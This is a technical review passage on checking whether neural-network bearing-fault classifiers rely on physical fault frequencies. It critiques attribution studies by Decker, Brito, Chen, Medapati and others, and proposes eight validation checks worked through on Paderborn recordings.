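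Some of the test signals were probably also used in training. The six bearings supply 5,760 signals at this speed, which leaves about 500 healthy signals outside the training set. But the envelope detector's results on natural damage imply about 1,300 false alarms, more than the number of healthy signals left. Unless the signals overlapped in time, the test reused healthy signals from training. The high precision on natural damage therefore does not show how often the networks would raise a false alarm on a new healthy bearing.

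Recall is more reliable because the naturally damaged bearings were not in the training data. But a network could still achieve high recall by memorising the six healthy bearings and classifying all others as faulty.

### Faults without a peak at BPFO

All three networks had much lower alignment on the undetectable faults. The share of attribution on BPFO and its multiples was low, and the decibel version of the score was negative. Decker and colleagues infer that the networks detect these faults from other characteristics.

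The attribution method itself produces part of this gap. If a signal has little energy at BPFO, integrated gradients with a reference of zeros will tend to give that frequency a small score regardless of what the network has learned. A detector that responds only to vibration energy would show the same gap. The sample of undetectable faults may also be small, because the envelope detector missed 18.5% of the training faults and a random draw of 200 would include only about 37 of those.

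The networks must have used some information to find the faults that the envelope detector missed. On natural damage, the detector missed 24.9% of the faulty signals and the convolutional network missed only 4.4%. The network therefore caught at least 82% of the signals that the detector missed, and these came from bearings that were not in its training data.

This could be a valid but rig-specific sign of damage that envelope analysis misses, such as a resonance excited by irregular impacts. Alternatively, the network may have memorised the healthy bearings and reported a fault whenever it did not recognise the bearing. The results at 900 rpm count against this second explanation. The network classified 42% of the faulty signals at that speed as healthy, but if it had relied on memorisation, it should have classified healthy signals as faulty instead.

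The alignment score cannot distinguish real fault evidence outside BPFO from spurious cues, because it treats all attribution away from BPFO as noise. Attribution to a resonance strengthened by damage lowers the score as much as attribution to mains hum. Decker and colleagues advise choosing between similarly accurate models by their alignment on detectable faults. This is sensible, but it does not examine what the models base their other diagnoses on.

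Retraining the network with only four of the healthy bearings would be more informative. If it still separated undetectable faults from the other two healthy bearings, it could not be relying on the identity of the healthy bearings. Testing on a second rig would show whether the cue depends on the first rig.

### Agreement without a rival explanation

Decker and colleagues compared networks that turned out to differ in quality. In many other studies, researchers examine only one successful network, find that its attributions fall on the expected frequencies, and take this as confirmation. Brito, Susto and colleagues (2022) did this for bearing faults, gear faults and three other mechanical faults in *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI*.

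Their network learned from synthetic faults. They recorded a machine in its normal state and added the vibration that theory predicts for each fault: a sine wave at shaft speed for imbalance, the mesh frequency with its multiples and sidebands for a gear fault, and a train of impacts at BPFO or BPFI for a damaged race. The network then classified each spectrum as normal or as one of six faults. Its best average accuracy on real recordings was 98.1% for a bearing that ran until it failed, 92.5% for a gearbox, and 95.5% for a test bench with imbalance, misalignment and looseness.

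They then applied Grad-CAM to one randomly chosen recording per class. For the failed bearing, the map highlighted a high-frequency region, and they concluded that the network used frequencies associated with BPFO. But the BPFO is 236.4 Hz, and the new energy in those recordings lies between 3,000 and 6,000 Hz. The map shows the carrier, which impacts from an inner-race defect would also excite.

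The network's classifications are better evidence. On average, it correctly classified 446 of the 453 recordings with outer-race damage, and it classified none as inner-race damage. If the synthetic impacts of both classes excited the same resonance, the network must have distinguished them by their repetition rate.

The gear maps have a similar weakness. Grad-CAM marked the 711 Hz mesh frequency for the healthy gearbox and its multiples and sidebands for the damaged one. These lines also stand out in the recordings, so a method that merely marks prominent peaks would produce the same maps. On the test bench, the map for looseness emphasised the line at three times shaft speed. Brito and colleagues had also put that line into their synthetic misalignment signals, so it could not by itself distinguish looseness from misalignment.

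Every normal recording served as the basis for all seven classes, so sensor position, load and bearing identity could not predict the label. This protected the network against many spurious cues, but it also almost guaranteed agreement with the fault frequencies, because the added frequencies were the only systematic difference the network could learn from.

Bayes' rule shows how much agreement is worth. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a classifier uses the fault frequency, $\bar H$ the hypothesis that it uses something else, and $A$ the observation that its attributions fall on that frequency. Then

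$$\frac{P(H\mid A)}{P(\bar H\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid H)}{P(A\mid\bar H)}\cdot\frac{P(H)}{P(\bar H)}$$

Suppose that both hypotheses are equally likely at first and that a sound classifier shows agreement 95% of the time. If a classifier that relies on the level of a resonance shows agreement 80% of the time, observing agreement raises the probability of $H$ from 50% to only 54%. If it shows agreement 10% of the time, the probability rises to 90%. The rate for the resonance-based classifier therefore matters most, and researchers could measure such a rate by computing attributions for a network known to use a cue other than the fault frequencies. Brito and colleagues tested no such network.

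More recent work has improved the explanations but has not added this comparison. *DiffLIME* (Solis-Martin, Galan-Paez and Borrego-Diaz, 2025) presents a version of LIME that uses a generative model to produce its altered recordings and can score attributes such as frequency components and the envelope. The paper compares this version with ordinary LIME on coherence, stability and selectivity. A stable method gives similar explanations for similar recordings, which is useful, but the explanations for a network that recognises individual bearings could be just as stable.

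### A network that predicts the fault frequency

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise attribution maps in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* because the maps contain no theoretical value to check them against, so an expert usually has to judge them by eye. The work they discuss includes a 2024 paper by Yan, Xing and colleagues on the relation between SHAP values and fault characteristic frequencies. The criticism does not apply to the alignment score of Decker and colleagues, because that score uses the calculated BPFO.

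Their alternative is a network that also predicts the characteristic frequency in hertz. During training, the target for this output is BPFO or BPFI for a damaged race and the shaft frequency for a healthy bearing. In use, an engineer calculates the theoretical frequency for the predicted class and compares it with the frequency the network predicts. A large difference is a warning, and the check does not require the true label.

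They tested it on artificially damaged Paderborn bearings running at 1,500 rpm. The additional output did not measurably reduce accuracy, which was 98.7%. The predicted frequency was off by an average of 1.3 Hz for outer-race faults and 12.4 Hz for inner-race faults. The table covers the signals the network diagnosed as faulty.

| Deviation from theory | Diagnoses | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
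| Up to 5 Hz | 14,315 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 5–10 Hz | 1,720 | 9 | 0.52% |
| 10–20 Hz | 658 | 11 | 1.67% |
| Over 20 Hz | 1,339 | 205 | 15.31% |

The deviation helps identify wrong diagnoses, but the network's ordinary confidence score does so better. Given one wrong and one correct diagnosis, the deviation identifies the wrong one 97.0% of the time and the confidence score 98.3%. On a second dataset, from Jiangnan University, the figures are 87.1% and 96.9%. The deviation is most useful for catching wrong diagnoses with high confidence scores. Among Paderborn diagnoses with a confidence above 99%, 7 of 905 were wrong when the deviation exceeded 10 Hz, compared with 7 of 15,960 when it did not.

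The check fails when both outputs make the same mistake. The network classified 182 faulty signals as healthy, and for most of the missed inner-race faults it also predicted a frequency close to the shaft frequency, the target for a healthy bearing. Because the two outputs agreed, the check gave no warning. These missed faults make up about 44% of all errors and are the most serious kind. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that catching them requires evidence that does not come from the same internal features.

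The network can also hardly derive its predicted frequency from how often impacts repeat, because each signal lasts 16 ms, long enough for only about 1.2 outer-race impacts. Chen, Liu and colleagues suppose that it relies on features such as how fast the resonance decays. At a single speed, it could recognise the class and return the corresponding frequency.

To discourage this, they stretched or compressed half the training signals in time by up to 25% and scaled the target frequency to match. But stretching a recording also scales its resonance frequencies by the same factor. A network could estimate the factor from the position of a resonance and multiply it by the class's usual frequency, without using the rhythm of the impacts.

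The Jiangnan recordings cover three speeds, so a fixed frequency per class is not enough. The network's average error was 6.1 Hz, compared with 9.4 Hz for the best fixed values, so the network used some information about speed, but not necessarily the impact rate. The inner-race class in that dataset also comes from a different bearing type (NU205) than the other classes (N205), so a network could recognise the type instead of the damage.

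Both datasets consist of half-overlapping segments split at random, so the test segments come from bearings that are also in the training data and often share samples with it. The check has not been tested on a new bearing, where a classifier that relies on bearing identity is most likely to fail and where both outputs could easily be wrong together. A separate envelope analysis of the full four-second recording would be more independent because it shares nothing with the network, and it can resolve 0.25 Hz.

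### Four years of motor recordings

Laboratory datasets usually come from a single short campaign, but Medapati (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Multi-Sensor Data for Motor Condition Monitoring*, used recordings that the motor manufacturer ABB collected on one test bed from 2022 to 2025. The test bed has three motors of the same model: one with a healthy bearing, one with about 0.2 g of metal dust in its bearing, and one with about 1 g. A sensor on each motor's terminal block measured vibration in three directions.

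The recordings cover 57 speeds up to 1,500 rpm. Medapati trained each model on 56 speeds and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every speed. A convolutional network given the waveform averaged 99.8% accuracy at separating healthy from damaged bearings and 98.5% at separating all three states. The networks of Decker and colleagues had trained at a single speed and missed many faults at another, so Medapati's results suggest that training on many speeds helps a network cope with a new one.

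However, each class comes from a single motor, and all three motors are in the training data every time, so the network can classify correctly by recognising the motor. In three of the four years, the healthy motor's background vibration was about 20 decibels lower than the others' across the whole frequency range. Damage could cause this, but so could differences between the motors or in how the sensors were mounted.

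The low-speed results make it more plausible that the network was recognizing the motor. At 50 rpm, each signal covers only 0.15 of a turn, which is shorter than the usual interval between impacts from a race defect. The network still separated healthy from damaged bearings with 98.95% accuracy.

Medapati gives the speed range as 0 to 1,500 rpm. A mean accuracy of 99.81% over 57 speeds means that the errors add up to 10.8 percentage points, and the ten speeds with published results account for 1.9 of them. If one of the speeds really was zero, accuracy at standstill must therefore have been at least 90%, although vibration cannot reveal damage in a bearing that is not turning.

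Medapati used DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, to explain the networks' predictions. The waveform network also received the shaft speed as an input, and DeepSHAP assigned that input almost no importance. Medapati takes this as confirmation that the predictions rest on genuine fault signatures rather than speed.

The network's disregard for the speed input is weak evidence that it avoided spurious cues. All three motors contributed similar amounts of data in every recording session, so speed could not have predicted the label. A network that recognised the motors would also have ignored speed, and the attribution did not test for this cue, which was the most useful one.

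The other attributions are totals for each sensor direction. One radial direction received 51% of the attribution in the waveform network and 41% in a second network that used spectra. These totals cannot be compared with fault frequencies, and dust also does not produce a single pit with a predictable impact rate. Medapati also reports that vibration along the shaft separates the classes best above 1,200 rpm in both networks. The thesis's figures support this only for the waveform network. In the spectrum network, that direction separated the classes least at both 1,200 and 1,500 rpm.

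Swapping the bearings between the motors would be a direct test. If the network still classified the first motor as healthy when that motor was fitted with the most heavily contaminated bearing, the network would have learned to recognise the motor.

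## A procedure for checking an attribution against fault physics

An attribution that falls on a fault frequency means little until someone has measured how often a classifier that relies on a different cue would produce the same attribution. Eight checks can help measure this. The worked example is a network that separates healthy bearings from those with outer-race damage in the Paderborn recordings at 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm). Like the networks of Decker and colleagues, it takes quarter-second waveforms as input, and integrated gradients scores each point of the envelope spectrum.

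| Step | Check | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix frequencies, tolerance and number of multiples in advance | Published for bearings |
| 2 | Compute the score expected by chance | Correction published for time series; use with alignment scores is new |
| 3 | Remove bands that collide with other sources | New |
| 4 | Score the attribution at the frequencies of a bearing that is not installed | New; a similar contrast exists for simulated impacts |
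| 5 | Repeat with random weights or shuffled labels | Published for images; shuffling by bearing is new |
| 6 | Change the speed | Scores at a second speed published for bearings; testing for the predicted shift is new |
| 7 | Remove or transplant the marked component | Removal published for machine sound and circuit breakers; the transplant is new |
| 8 | Test on unseen bearings | Published for bearings |

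The parts marked as new are proposals that still need testing on real networks.

### Frequencies and chance levels

Chen, Liu and colleagues give a BPFO of 76.32 Hz and a BPFI of 123.68 Hz for this bearing at 1,500 rpm. They add up to 200 Hz, which is correct for eight balls at 25 turns per second. An engineer should write down these frequencies, the number of multiples, the tolerance and the frequency range before computing any attribution. Someone who chooses them afterwards can usually find a combination that makes the score look good.

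Published methods differ in how many multiples of BPFO they score. Decker and colleagues score BPFO and ten further multiples, each with a tolerance of 2%. *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (2023) uses only BPFO and the next two multiples. Its bands also widen in proportion to frequency, so an error in the measured shaft speed does not push the higher lines out of their bands. The table shows how much of the envelope spectrum such bands cover.

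| Bands | Total width | Share of 0–32 kHz | Share of 0–1 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 lines, ±2% | 201 Hz | 0.63% | 20% |
| 11 lines, ±1% | 101 Hz | 0.31% | 10% |
| 3 lines, ±2% | 18 Hz | 0.06% | 1.8% |

These shares are the chance levels for an attribution spread evenly over the range. If a network responds only to slow changes in amplitude, its attribution may lie almost entirely below 1 kHz, and the chance level for the full range is then too easy to exceed. The chance level should therefore be calculated over the range that contains most of the attribution.

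Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, correct an overlap score for chance by subtracting the random level and rescaling the rest. The same correction works for the informative attribution share (IAS). With a chance level $c$,

$$\text{IAS}'=\frac{\text{IAS}-c}{1-c}$$

An IAS of 30% stays at almost 30% if $c$ is 0.63%, but drops to 12% if $c$ is 20%.

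### Bands that collide

A band around a multiple of BPFO may also contain a line from another source. With a tolerance of 2%, the band around the fifth multiple of BPFO (381.6 Hz) overlaps the band around the third multiple of BPFI (371.0 Hz). The bands around the eighth, tenth and eleventh multiples of BPFO also overlap bands around multiples of BPFI. This matters most for a classifier that also has an inner-race class.

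The shaft is a bigger problem because all 11 bands contain a multiple of shaft speed. BPFO is 3.053 times shaft speed, only 1.8% above a whole number, so their multiples fall close together. For example, the band around the third multiple of BPFO, 229.0 Hz, contains nine times shaft speed, 225 Hz. Removing that one band does not help, and an unbalanced or misaligned shaft could produce a high alignment score even if the bearing is healthy. Changing the speed does not separate the bearing and shaft frequencies, since both scale with it.

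If the bands are narrowed to ±1%, none of the 11 contains a multiple of shaft speed, and only the eighth still overlaps a multiple of BPFI. The BPFO that Lessmeier and colleagues measured is well within the narrower band. Before choosing this width, an engineer can check the slip in the full four-second recordings, whose spectral points are 0.25 Hz apart.

The attribution has coarser frequency spacing because it uses the network's segment length. A quarter-second segment gives points 4 Hz apart, so BPFO at 76.3 Hz and three times shaft speed at 75 Hz are both closest to the point at 76 Hz. At the second multiple, the shaft line at 150 Hz lies midway between two points and leaks into both. The gap between the BPFO and shaft lines grows by 1.32 Hz with each multiple and exceeds the point spacing from the fourth onwards.

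That leaves the fourth to eleventh multiples, except the eighth. Their ±1% bands cover 79 Hz, so about 8% of the attribution below 1 kHz would fall in them by chance. If the attribution is high only at the first three lines, the network may be using shaft vibration. Separating BPFO itself from the shaft line would require segments of at least 0.76 seconds, which means training a new network.

### A bearing that is not in the machine

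The next control scores the same attribution at the fault frequencies of a different bearing. The CWRU bearing, for example, would have a BPFO of 89.6 Hz at this speed. If the attribution scores as well at that bearing's frequencies as at the real one's, it is merely spread over low frequencies or covers many peaks.

A single wrong bearing is an unreliable control. The sixth CWRU line, at 538 Hz, overlaps the seventh real one at 534 Hz and must be excluded. Other CWRU lines fall almost on multiples of shaft speed, such as 450 and 625 Hz, and could score well for that reason. A fairer test is to generate a few hundred fictitious impact rates, drop those whose lines overlap the real bearing's lines or multiples of shaft speed, use bands of the same width in hertz, and report where the real BPFO ranks among them.

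The closest published precedent uses simulated signals. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) generated two sets of decaying impacts, one repeating at BPFO and the other at random rates, and varied the resonance, strength and noise in both. They fed the signals to a trained network and fitted a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. The direction that separates the sets represents "modulated at BPFO". The score is the share of real outer-race recordings for which moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the network's outer-race output.

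The method works only if the activations separate the two sets. Of five network types trained on CWRU and Paderborn data, only DenseNet and ResNet separated them consistently. All five had classified the CWRU recordings accurately, which suggests that some did so without a clear internal representation of the impact rate, although the simulated signals may also have been too unlike the training data. DenseNet responded more strongly than ResNet to the correct rate on CWRU.

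A real recording of an outer-race fault usually has its envelope peaks at the bearing's actual BPFO, so an attribution that just copies the recording would pass the wrong-bearing control. Detecting a copy requires changing the network.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of attribution maps for image classifiers. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of the original network. An attribution that barely changes in either test cannot explain what the original network learned.

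Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the scores kept their sign. With the sign, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but without it the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised.

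This is a direct warning for fault diagnosis, because both alignment scores of Decker and colleagues discard the sign. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients multiplies each envelope component $z_k$ by an average gradient. If random weights produce gradients of random sign and similar size at all frequencies, the expected squared score is proportional to $|z_k|^2$, and the decibel version of the alignment score becomes roughly

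$$\text{ISNR}_{\text{random}}\approx 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{k\in\mathcal I}|z_k|^2}{\sum_{k\notin\mathcal I}|z_k|^2}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the recording, so strong peaks at BPFO would produce a high alignment score even for a network that has learned nothing.

Real networks with random weights still respond more strongly to some frequencies than others, so it is better to measure this baseline than to calculate it. An engineer can create twenty untrained copies of the network and compute attribution scores for the same recordings with each. Only the amount by which the trained network's score exceeds theirs counts as evidence. It is also worth recording whether the summed score at multiples of BPFO is positive. It should be positive for nearly every detected fault if the trained network uses BPFO correctly, and about half the time in the untrained copies.

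Shuffling labels can be more informative here than in the image experiments if the engineer shuffles them by bearing. The training data of Decker and colleagues contain six healthy and six damaged bearings, so there are 400 ways to label three of each "fault" and the rest "healthy". Damage then no longer predicts the label, and a network that fits these labels has to recognise individual bearings. Its alignment score on damaged bearings labelled "fault" estimates how often agreement occurs without sound reasoning, which is the rate required to apply Bayes' rule. The estimate may be somewhat high because the network could use the rhythm of the damage to help tell the bearings apart.

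Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later criticised the test with random weights in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They showed that maps of pure noise pass easily, since two unrelated noise maps have nothing in common, and that a sound method may fail. If the untouched lower layers ignore part of an input, that part stays irrelevant whatever the random upper layers do, so a faithful map has to stay partly the same. In networks with connections that bypass layers, even the outputs can stay similar. The class scores of one such network still correlated with the originals after the team randomised a layer.

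Binder and colleagues also found that the test can contradict removal tests. Guided backpropagation did badly on the test with random weights, but when they blurred the marked parts of images, it predicted the effect on the output better than integrated gradients did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label.

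These criticisms weaken the random-weight test less when it serves as a baseline for one alignment score than when it is used to rank attribution methods. A noise map would pass the test, but its alignment score would be at chance level even for the trained network. Randomising all the layers instead of only the upper ones removes the problem of untouched lower layers.

### A second speed

If the network has learned how many impacts occur per shaft revolution, its attribution for an outer-race fault should move from 76.3 Hz to 45.8 Hz when the shaft slows to 900 rpm, while a resonance or a mains line stays at the same frequency. To see whether the network relies on a resonance, the engineer also needs a frequency or cyclic-spectral attribution.

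The lower speed also makes mains hum easier to distinguish. European mains runs at 50 Hz. At 1,500 rpm, each multiple of 50 Hz coincides with a multiple of shaft speed, and 150 Hz also lies within 2% of twice BPFO. At 900 rpm, none of the first nine BPFO bands contains a multiple of 50 Hz.

Decker and colleagues report that alignment was generally low at 900 rpm. The attributions may have stayed near 76 Hz, but the 2% band around 45.8 Hz also contains no spectral point at their segment length, which alone lowers the score. Scoring the spectral points nearest 45.8 Hz and 76.3 Hz in the same attribution would help decide between the two explanations. The engineer should include missed faults as well as detected ones, because the missed faults show most clearly whether the network relies on a fixed frequency.

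### Removing the marked component

These controls leave the recording unchanged, so they don't directly test whether the diagnosis depends on the marked frequencies. To test that, an engineer computes the amplitude envelope $A(t)$ of a faulty recording and filters out of it the bands around BPFO and its multiples, keeping the mean. The engineer then rebuilds the waveform with the original phase and rescales it as in training. If the diagnosis depends on amplitude variation at those frequencies, the score for "outer-race fault" should fall.

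A drop in the classifier's confidence is easier to judge in log-odds than in probability. Going from 99.99% to 99% halves the log-odds, from 9.2 to 4.6, though the change in probability looks negligible.

The fall also needs a comparison, because any alteration can disturb a network. *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers* (Hsu, Frusque and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a comparison on a machine that has no characteristic frequency, because a breaker's contacts open in a single movement, without rotation or repeated impacts. Hsu, Frusque and colleagues recorded one breaker with three accelerometers and a microphone. They changed the tension of its spring by 10% in either direction and thinned the oil in its damper. An algorithm sorted the recordings into five clusters without seeing the fault labels, and a small network learned to reproduce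 the clusters.

Hsu and colleagues applied integrated gradients to that network, using the average healthy spectrogram as the reference. They then zeroed up to 30% of each spectrogram's 51,200 values, either in order of attribution or at random. Zeroing them in order of attribution changed the network's confidence much more. The attributions therefore contain information about what the network uses, and this test required no theory of the breaker.

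Random removal was probably too weak a comparison. Important values tend to lie together in a spectrogram, so removal by attribution cuts out patches, whereas random removal leaves scattered holes that a convolutional network can partly compensate for. Removing random patches of similar size would be a stricter comparison. The test also cannot show that the cue is legitimate. The healthy recordings formed two subgroups that matched two days of measurement. If a network had learned to recognise the day, the test would have confirmed that cue as convincingly as one from a worn damper.

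For the Paderborn example, the corresponding control removes other envelope bands. One version should remove the same number of spectral points, and another the same amount of energy. Matching the energy matters because a faulty recording has high peaks at BPFO, so removing them alters the waveform more than removing an equal number of random points.

### Evidence on removal tests

Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, applied removal to machine sounds. Their network learns from normal sounds and gives new ones an anomaly score. They blanked out one frequency band at a time, such as 0 to 1,600 Hz, measured how much the output changed, and checked whether the bands that changed it most also had the highest attributions. Occlusion, which scores a part of the input by covering it, agreed best with the measured changes, while gradient-based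 methods often failed to identify the right bands. This is a reason to compute the Paderborn network's envelope attribution by occlusion as well as by integrated gradients.

Two features of the design limit this result. Occlusion is a removal test, so it has an advantage when removal is the standard. Buck and colleagues also retrained the network after blanking out each band. A retrained network can switch to other evidence, so a small change may mean that the band is replaceable, even if the original network relied on it. To find out what an existing fault classifier uses, the test must leave its weights unchanged. Bands 1,600 Hz wide would also be too wide to separate BPFO from BPFI in the envelope, where they are 47 Hz apart.

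The choice of replacement can bias a removal test towards one class. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues tested five attribution methods on four public datasets with several replacements, including zeros and noise. The replacements that worked best on average often had the most unequal effects across classes, probably because a network can associate the replacement value itself with one class.

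Removing envelope peaks is a suitable test for the fault class, because it makes a damaged bearing look healthier and the fault score should fall. Removing peaks from a healthy recording also makes it look healthier, so the healthy score may not fall even if the attribution is correct. Healthy recordings therefore need the opposite test, which adds peaks.

To compare removal with overlap, Baer and colleagues hid a short pattern in noise and varied its strength or length between two classes. Attributions for the class with the stronger or longer pattern scored higher on overlap with the pattern in seven of eight datasets, but lower on removal in six of eight. The correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A network may need only the edge of a pattern, in which case a faithful attribution covers little of it. An alignment score is a kind of overlap score, so the removal test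 is still needed when alignment is good.

### Transplanting a rhythm

To add evidence to a healthy recording, an engineer can multiply its amplitude by a repeating pattern $p(t)$ of impacts that average to zero over a cycle:

$$x'(t)=A(t)\,\big[1+m\,p(t)\big]\cos\psi(t)$$

The strength $m$ should be small enough to keep the amplitude positive. One version repeats the pattern at 76.3 Hz and another at 89.6 Hz, the rate for the CWRU bearing. Everything else, including the shape, strength and carrier, is the same.

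A network that has learned the outer-race rhythm should predict a fault when the transplanted bursts repeat at 76.3 Hz, but not at 89.6 Hz. If it predicts a fault at both rates, it responds to bursts in general. If it predicts no fault at either rate, the transplant may be too weak, or the prediction may also depend on the resonance of a damaged bearing. Transplanting the pattern into recordings with different resonances would test whether resonance matters.

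### New bearings

The last check needs a data split by bearing that includes the healthy bearings, and its precision depends on the number of bearings rather than the number of segments. If a network recognises all five bearings with natural outer-race damage that Decker and colleagues used, and each bearing counts as either recognised or missed, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate of only 55%. Two held-out healthy bearings without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. Rotating all six healthy bearings through the test set without a false alarm, with a new training run each time, lowers that limit to about 39%.

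### Reading the results together

| Result | Likely reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High alignment, equally high with random weights | The score reflects peaks in the recording | Remove the bands |
| High alignment, removal has no more effect than random removal | The network does not need the peaks, or other evidence replaces them | Flatten the whole amplitude |
| High alignment at 1,500 rpm, attribution stays near 76 Hz at 900 rpm | The network learned a fixed frequency | Retrain on several speeds |
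| High alignment, removal matters, poor results on new bearings | The network uses the rhythm together with something specific to the training bearings | Transplant the rhythm into the new recordings |
| Low alignment, good results on new bearings | A real sign of damage outside the scored bands, or an unfaithful attribution | Remove what the attribution marks; try a second machine |
| Low alignment, poor results on new bearings | A spurious cue or one specific to the bearing or rig | Transplant the marked component into healthy recordings |
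| High alignment, all other checks passed | The network uses the fault rhythm or something that accompanies it | Vary the load; try a second machine |

The easiest result to misread is an attribution that aligns closely with the fault frequencies when removing those frequencies has no effect. Any one of several multiples of BPFO may be enough for the network to make the diagnosis, so an engineer who removes them one at a time will see no change. Completely flattening the signal's amplitude removes them all at once. If the diagnosis still doesn't change, the network must be using the carrier or the traces that the impacts leave in the phase.

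Low alignment is no reason to reject a classifier that transfers well, because forcing it to rely on BPFO could make it miss faults that leave no peak at that frequency. Its cue may still depend on the rig. Shifting the carrier by a few hundred hertz gives a first indication of whether it does, and testing on recordings from another machine gives a better one.

### Cues that accompany the fault frequency

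Some cues, such as load, can pass all eight checks because they occur together with BPFO. Even healthy bearings show some activity at BPFO, and a heavier load may strengthen it. If all the faulty recordings came from heavily loaded machines, a network could use the strength of the BPFO line as a measure of load. Its attribution would fall on the right frequency and follow the shaft speed, removing that line would change the diagnosis, and tests on new bearings recorded under the same plan would seem to confirm the result. Only a test on a healthy bearing under heavy load would expose the error, which is possible with the Paderborn recordings at 400 and 1,000 N.

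The level of a resonance is another substitute for the repetition rate of impacts, because it rises with each impact. Such a substitute can work very well. For example, the network of Chen, Liu and colleagues predicted BPFO closely from segments too short to show how often impacts repeat.

The procedure is also of little use for the healthy class, for which physics predicts no frequency, or for damage that leaves no peak at BPFO. It also depends on someone suspecting the right cue. In the image experiments with planted artefacts, Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method that ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. In fault diagnosis, such a ranking could show that a decision depends mostly on recordings of one bearing or one day. But people who did not know about the planted cue also failed to find it with this method.
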